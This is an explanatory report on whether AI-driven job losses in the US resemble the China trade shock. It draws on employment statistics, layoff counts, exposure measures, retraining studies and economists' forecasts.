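The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, whatever the cause, and compares that pace with the pace when workplaces adopted computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. The mix has changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early months of those technologies, but not by enough to suggest major disruption, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The lab also found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

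The method doesn't need to exclude rival causes, because it would detect a large disruption from any of them. Its weakness is with small ones. A standard measure of change in the occupational mix is

*D* = ½ × sum over occupations of |*s*₁ − *s*₀|

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are an occupation's share of all workers before and after. Suppose an occupation with 1 percent of workers loses a fifth of its jobs and everyone affected moves to other occupations. *D* rises by just 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary changes could easily hide. If young people stop entering an occupation while older workers stay longer, *D* may not move at all. Brookings, a research institute that worked with the lab, concedes that the approach could miss a small fire on the stove, though not a burning house.

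### Unemployment among exposed workers

In March 2026, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory found no increase in unemployment in the occupations where people use Claude most. Their paper, *Labor market impacts of AI*, also found a 14 percent relative decline in the hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds into jobs exposed to AI, but the decline was barely distinguishable from chance. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) also found little or no effect on unemployment in exposed occupations, and found that earnings there had risen.

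Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated the comparison in July and again found no relative rise. He wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market and didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He attributes this to AI's uneven abilities, since there is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and people still have to direct it and catch its mistakes. An AI company has an interest in reassuring the public, but McCrory was contradicting his chief executive's warnings.

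Comparing workers more exposed to AI with those less exposed removes the effect of a general slump. It also removes any effect of AI that both groups share, as similar comparisons did with the China shock.

McCrory's result is compatible with the payroll study because unemployment statistics classify people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If she works in a café, she counts as employed in an occupation with little exposure to AI. If she has never worked, she has no occupation in the statistics, like the 778,000 unemployed new entrants in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October.

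### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers increasingly give AI as a reason for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts announced job cuts and the reasons given. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 (21 percent) of the eleven-month total to AI, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

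Even if all 142,393 announced job cuts were real and immediate, they would equal only about 6 percent of normal American displacement over eleven months. November's count was also more than 16 times October's, too large a jump in one month to reflect a change in firms' ability to replace workers. A few large announcements can move the total that much, and some describe cuts planned for years later. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

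Employers also choose the reason they give for layoffs, and nobody checks it. They may cite AI because investors would rather hear about it than about weak sales, a practice that critics call "AI washing". A company might also lay people off to pay for AI, without AI doing any of their work. Announced cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 percent from the first eleven months of 2025, while total announced cuts fell by 41 percent. Some of that fall came from government, which had made huge cuts in 2025, but cuts in the rest of the economy also fell by more than a fifth. Employers may partly be giving a new reason for layoffs they would have made anyway.

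The count can also be too low. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs within a few months from October 2025 while pushing into AI, but said it wanted less bureaucracy, according to Briefly. A firm that stops hiring juniors also has no layoff to announce. The November figures suggest that AI is becoming a reason, or an excuse, for layoffs in more industries. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm behind the figures, said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

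### How large a loss national figures could miss

The national unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. When unemployment is around 6 percent, the monthly change has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The margin is a little smaller at 4 percent. In a labour force of 170.7 million, 0.3 points is about 510,000 people.

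The share of a group's jobs that would have to disappear to produce such a change is

*d* = 510,000 / (*N* × *f*)

Here *N* is the number of workers in the group, and *f* is the share of those losing work who look for another job and so count as unemployed. In the 2013 China study, *f* was about 0.29. The number of employed 16-to-24-year-olds is the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) figure for July, when many students have summer jobs.

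| Group | Loss needed if all look for work | Loss needed if 29 percent do |
|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 16 to 24 (21.3 million) | 2.4 percent | 8.3 percent |
| A hypothetical group of 5 million | 10 percent | 35 percent |
| A hypothetical occupation of 1 million | 51 percent | Not visible even if every job goes |

These figures assume that nobody finds other work. If half of the people affected did, the losses needed would double.

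They also assume the loss happens within a month. If the 5 million are young people in exposed jobs, and their employment falls by 11 percent over 43 months, as in the payroll data, the loss is about 13,000 jobs a month. The official count of jobs has a margin of error of 122,000 a month, and its revisions can also be much larger than 13,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of the jobs added in September 2026 from 29,000 to 60,000, then lowered it to 3,000 a month later, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

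Slow losses add up, and yearly averages are more precise than monthly figures, but over a year or more other changes also move the unemployment rate. In November 2026 the US rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent, although employers cut 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong", while another called it "shockingly bad". CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, so even a visible slowdown wouldn't by itself suggest that AI was the cause.

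Looking at smaller groups in the same survey doesn't solve the problem. If each household has two adults, each adult surveyed represents about 2,300 people. The survey would then include roughly 40 young workers from an occupation that employs 100,000 of them, and if that employment fell by a fifth, it would count about eight fewer. The monthly survey of employers is much larger but doesn't record workers' ages or occupations. In SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work*, a task force led by two senators concluded that the country needs new ways to collect data because employment statistics show such changes too late.

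Losses could also be concentrated in particular places. In the payroll data, employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 21 percent in the West, 13 percent in the Northeast, 9 percent in the Midwest and 7 percent in the South. These regions are too large to show whether any particular town or city is in trouble.

The leading estimate of the China shock's local damage appeared in 2013, twelve years after China joined the World Trade Organization and about three years after the competition had stopped intensifying. Monthly payroll records have made the first signs of damage from AI quicker to find, and the Stanford economists published their evidence less than three years after ChatGPT's release. More than a year later, economists still disagree about how much of the decline in employment AI caused.

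## Whether AI job losses would resemble the China shock

The China shock did lasting damage partly because it hit workers without degrees in towns with little other work. AI mainly threatens office work, which employs many graduates and exists in almost every town. The Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, therefore argues that people and places would probably recover much more easily from AI job losses. The argument is convincing for a moderate loss of jobs, but much less so for a large and sudden one.

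### Who is exposed, and where

EIG measured each industry's exposure to trade by the growth in Chinese imports from 1991 to 2007, as a share of the industry's output. That growth was 15 percentage points for tires and 70 for toys and sporting goods, but 82 percent of American workers were in industries where it was zero. EIG treats workers in industries with growth of 15 points or more as highly exposed. They made up 5 percent of workers, or about 6 million people, all in manufacturing.

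Exposure to AI can't be measured by counting imports, so EIG uses ratings that Eloundou and co-authors published in 2024. People and an early version of GPT-4 judged whether AI, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time each task takes. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. Nobody knows how high that share must be before jobs are at risk, so EIG tries several cut-offs. Less than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where 90 percent of tasks meet the standard, but 27 percent are in occupations where at least half do.

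| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | At least half of tasks exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5 percent | 27 percent |
| High-school education or less | More than half | 17 percent |
| Advanced degree | 6 percent | 18 percent |
| In the best-paid third of workers | About a third | 43 percent |

Americans are better educated than they were in 1991, but the difference between the two groups remains when EIG compares each with other workers of its own time. This difference matters because graduates and well-paid workers coped better with Chinese imports, the Great Recession and the decline of coal.

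Exposure to AI is also spread more evenly across the country. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, and the next forty had 3.2 times. The ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. They tend to have more graduates than other places, whereas the places most exposed to Chinese imports had fewer.

### From exposure to lost jobs

Neither measure predicts how many people will lose their jobs. EIG estimates that Chinese imports eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs, some of them outside manufacturing, compared with 6 million highly exposed workers. Many exposed firms evidently adapted without layoffs.

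Even the direction of AI's effect on jobs is uncertain. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, and AI halves the time they need for half of their work. The same claims now take 75 clerks. If lower costs bring in a third more business, all 100 keep their jobs, but if business doesn't grow, the insurer needs 25 fewer. If AI instead halves the time for 90 percent of the work, the same claims take 55 clerks, and business would have to grow by 82 percent to save every job.

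The more even spread of AI exposure, 1.2 compared with 5.8, is also reassuring only if total exposure is small, because each number is a multiple of a different average. Suppose, as a rough guide, that these multiples apply to the share of workers who are exposed. With a national average of 5 percent, the places hit hardest by Chinese imports would have had about 29 percent of their workers exposed. Under EIG's broadest definition of AI exposure, the average place already has 27 percent and the top ten have about 32 percent, so an ordinary city could be about as exposed as the worst-hit factory towns were. Under the narrowest definition, even the top ten have only about 1 percent.

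In the invented country with 150 million jobs, 27 percent is about 40 million workers. If a third of them lost their jobs, the upper end of what EIG's figures for China imply, 13.5 million jobs would go. Because the losses are spread out, the whole country can help replace them, at a rate of 3 million jobs a year. If the losses took four and a half years or longer, replacement would keep up. If they took two years, the country would end up 7.5 million jobs short, or 5 percent of the total. EIG thinks a loss that large and fast is unlikely, but accepts that it would be unprecedented and would make comparisons with the China shock pointless.

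### Clerical workers with few savings

Averages for such a large group hide the people in it who would struggle most. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores occupations out of 100 for adaptive capacity, meaning workers' ability to cope with job loss. The score gives equal weight to four factors: a typical worker's readily available savings, how well the workers' skills suit other jobs, the number of jobs per square mile where they live, and the share of them aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. Web designers score 100, while secretaries score 14, which means the average secretary is better placed than only 14 percent of American workers.

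The results broadly support EIG's view. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million have an above-average ability to cope with job loss. But 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter on this measure, and about 5 million of them are office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries.

Manning and Aguirre report that the 6.1 million falls to 3.3 million in a version of the study written for a book, which covers 300 occupations instead of 356. Moving one large occupation across the cut-off would be enough to explain most of that difference, since the 2.5 million office clerks score 22, just under the line. The exact count is therefore sensitive to small changes, but clerical workers dominate the group in both versions.

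These clerks have much in common with the factory workers who lost most to Chinese imports, but they aren't concentrated in a few towns. They and similar workers make up between 2.4 and 6.9 percent of the workforce in each of 927 urban areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many administrators. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share is only 2.9 percent.

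### What a degree is worth when similar jobs are exposed

The evidence that graduates cope well with job loss is more mixed than EIG suggests. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced graduates lost about 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school, because graduates had more training that only their old employer valued. But research in Sweden found smaller losses for the better educated.

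The advantage of workers exposed to AI also comes more from savings than from transferable skills. Across occupations, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with how well skills transfer. Savings let people search longer for work without cutting back on essentials, but there is little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs.

Even the skills that do transfer may lose some of their value. Manning and Aguirre measure transferability with a weighted average:

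transferability = sum over jobs of [*E* × (1 + *g*) × *s*] / sum over jobs of [*E* × (1 + *g*)]

For each job a worker might move to, *E* is the number of people who do it, *g* is its projected growth over ten years, and *s* is how similar its skills are to the worker's own. Suppose a data analyst could move to other office work, with a similarity of 0.9, or to care work, with a similarity of 0.3, and each employs a million people. The analyst's transferability is 0.6. If AI halves the number of jobs in other office work, transferability falls to 0.5, even though the analyst's skills have not changed. The real index uses official projections, so it would miss a sudden fall of this kind.

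Well-paid factory workers could escape competition from Chinese imports by changing industry. That is harder when AI affects many office jobs at once. Displaced workers can also crowd the jobs that remain. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care, which has little exposure to AI but would become a worse option if many of them moved there at the same time.

### Cafés and cleaners

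Exposure measures leave out people whose work AI can't do but whose customers or employers depend on office workers. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University, doubts that AI job losses would be evenly spread. He estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are vulnerable (Angelo, 2026, *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*). Fourteen metropolitan areas with a lot of knowledge work, including San Jose, New York and Boston, would lose 3.6 times as many jobs as traditional manufacturing areas and more than five times as much income.

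Chakravorti tries to predict job losses, while EIG measures only what AI could affect, so his map depends on more assumptions. But it shows why pay matters as well as the number of jobs. If a quarter of each dollar of lost pay would have become somebody else's local pay, as in the earlier factory town example, a factory worker on $40,000 supports $10,000 of other people's pay. An office worker on $120,000 supports $30,000, which is close to full-time pay in a café. That $30,000 is probably too high, because better-paid people save more and can keep spending after a layoff.

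Less educated people also lost many jobs outside manufacturing because of Chinese imports. If AI job losses had the same effect in cities, many of the people who lost work would be cooks and cleaners with few savings, who don't appear in EIG's comparison. Raleigh's graduates made it better placed than Hickory to recover from Chinese imports, but Raleigh is on Chakravorti's list because of the work those graduates do.

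### Interest rates and a national slump

One of EIG's two answers to the fear of huge, sudden job losses is that replacing millions of workers would take an enormous amount of computing hardware. Data centres take time to build and face political opposition, and the price of information-processing equipment has been rising at its fastest pace since 1959.

The other is that central banks can fight a national slump better than a local one, because they set one interest rate for the whole country. If AI raised unemployment in every city, the Federal Reserve could cut rates. Cheaper borrowing would increase spending, and employers would need more workers.

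This is an advantage of a dispersed shock, but the Great Recession shows its limits. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero, yet employment in the hardest-hit places hadn't fully recovered by 2016. Lower rates also don't give a claims clerk the training to work as a nurse. If the main obstacle is a queue for retraining, as in Levy Yeyati's model, the extra demand from lower rates does little to shorten it. Firms might even meet that demand by using more AI.

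### Retraining so far

Training has helped workers in exposed occupations, mostly by getting them out of those occupations. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people in federally funded training from 2012 to 2023. Trainees from highly exposed occupations were most often customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The economists matched each trainee with a similar worker from a similarly exposed occupation who had received only job-search help.

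Training raised the pay of exposed workers by about $1,470 a quarter. The average trainee had been earning around $40,000 a year, so the gain was roughly 15 percent. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed job gained about $1,040, or 29 percent less. In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed work.

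These results probably overstate what training would do in a crisis. The study includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters before and after the programme, so it leaves out anyone who trained and then found no work. The gains were largest when employers were short of staff, which is the opposite of what a large AI shock would bring. The programme also provided only about 1.67 million courses in twelve years. At that rate, it would take more than forty years to train the 6.1 million most vulnerable workers once each.

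Help would also have to reach people who lose their jobs one at a time. Trade Adjustment Assistance required officials to decide whether imports had caused a layoff, and AI's role in an office layoff would often be harder to prove. Leibenluft argues that any new programme should avoid such slow approvals, and that some places may need help even if job losses are spread widely.

### If AI makes skilled work easier

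A more optimistic possibility is that AI lets less skilled people do better jobs. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model this by writing a worker's output in a task as

output = *ℓ* × *γ* × *f*(*h*, *r*)

Here *ℓ* is the time spent on the task, *γ* is how productive people are at it in general, and *f* depends on how the worker's skills *h* compare with the skills *r* that the task requires. AI can augment a task by raising *γ*, which helps everyone who does it. It can automate the task, so that a machine does it instead. Or it can simplify the task by lowering *r*, which mainly helps people who lacked the skills. For example, AI might let a clerk draft a routine contract that once needed a lawyer.

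Althoff and Reichardt estimate how skills affect pay from a survey that has followed Americans since 1979, and use AI models to rate how AI could change each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent (from 5 to 3.8, for example). Current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45 percent rise in lifetime wages, even after the costs of adjusting, and the least skilled gain most. In the China shock, by contrast, low-paid workers lost most.

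These figures assume that everybody uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to take it up. When Althoff and Reichardt add the cost of adoption, which they estimate from current use, the pay ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. With such a small average gain, much of what people at the bottom gain must come from people nearer the top. The adoption figures describe an early stage, so this cost may fall as AI becomes easier to use.

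The model doesn't include queues for jobs or local slumps, so the real transition might be less smooth. It also weakens EIG's argument that graduates will cope because their skills are valuable elsewhere, since simplification in the model makes those skills less valuable everywhere. Althoff and Reichardt find that verbal skills lose the most value, along with degrees in law, political science and philosophy. If they are right, graduates might keep working but lose much of their pay advantage.

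### What economists expect

David Autor, whose research gave the China shock its name, says in Rogelberg (2026), *‘The gains will be substantial’*, that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat of the China trade shock", though he expects it to displace workers. The one similarity he sees is that a big change can happen quickly. In Gardels, *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, he lists three differences: AI's effects will be less local, it will change jobs instead of wiping out whole industries, and many firms will welcome it because it lets them produce more with less.

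The last difference could help or hurt workers. A firm that is doing well can move staff to other work, whereas a furniture factory undercut by imports may have to close. But a firm that profits from replacing people has good reason to do it quickly. Autor notes that the country has already lost millions of clerical jobs without anyone speaking of a "clerical shock", because there is no "clerical capital of America". The clerks may still have been harmed, but the decline was gradual. In Mounk, *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Autor says that a labour market can absorb a change of 10 percentage points over ten years but would struggle if it came overnight.

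Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the two shocks are alike and finds this encouraging. Cheap Chinese parts helped American businesses grow, and he expects AI to create more jobs than it replaces. He bases his comparison on the national economy after 2001, so it reveals little about the workers and towns that lost out.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence call for governments and companies to prepare. It warns of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Anton Korinek, an organizer who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*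 (2026) that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Autor, who co-directs the MIT Stone Center, also signed, according to the centre's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Signing is consistent with expecting AI job losses to differ from the China shock, because the statement describes only what AI could do, and a different kind of shock could still be dangerous.

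Forecasts give a better idea of how likely economists think this is. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. In the slow scenario, by 2030 AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it does the work of freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers better than any of them, and as cheaply and reliably. The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, a moderate scenario 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows their median forecasts for the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

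| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5 percent | 59.2 percent |
| If AI progress is rapid | 59.3 percent | 55.0 percent |
| All things considered | 61.0 percent | 58.3 percent |

Most of the decline in the slow scenario comes from an ageing population. The gap between slow and rapid progress in 2050 is 4.2 points, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs. Spread evenly over 25 years, that loss would be fairly gentle for a country of America's size, but more than half of the gap, 2.2 points or about 6 million people, opens by 2030. That is about 1.2 million people a year, compared with 200,000 jobs a year in the broadest estimate for the China shock. The 1.2 million figure also leaves out anyone who loses a good job and takes a worse one.

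The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario, with a typical range for 2050 of 45.5 to 61 percent. They disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. They answered before most of the rise in AI's Remote Labor Index score, so they might now put the chance of rapid progress above 14 percent.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, nearly 72 percent of respondents supported a retraining programme for people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. They thought it would add about 2.8 million people to the labour force by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, less than half of the 6 million. They gave it a 10 percent chance of happening.

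### The two shocks compared

| | China shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 200,000 jobs a year from 1999 to 2011, in the broadest estimate | No large national loss so far; about 1.2 million people a year leaving the labour force until 2030 in the economists' rapid scenario |
| Size | 5 percent of workers highly exposed; 1 to 2.4 million jobs lost in most estimates | From under 1 to 27 percent of workers exposed, depending on the cut-off; eventual job losses unknown |
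| Place | Factory towns, mostly in the South and Midwest; top ten zones had 5.8 times average exposure | Nearly everywhere; top ten zones have 1.2 times average exposure, but income losses could be concentrated in big cities |
| Worker | Mostly people without degrees; the lowest-paid lost most | Mostly graduates, but also 3 to 6 million workers, mainly clerical, with few means of coping |
| Escape route | Work outside manufacturing, which paid the best-paid workers well but most others less; few moved away | Less exposed work, often after retraining; harder to find if many occupations shrink at once |
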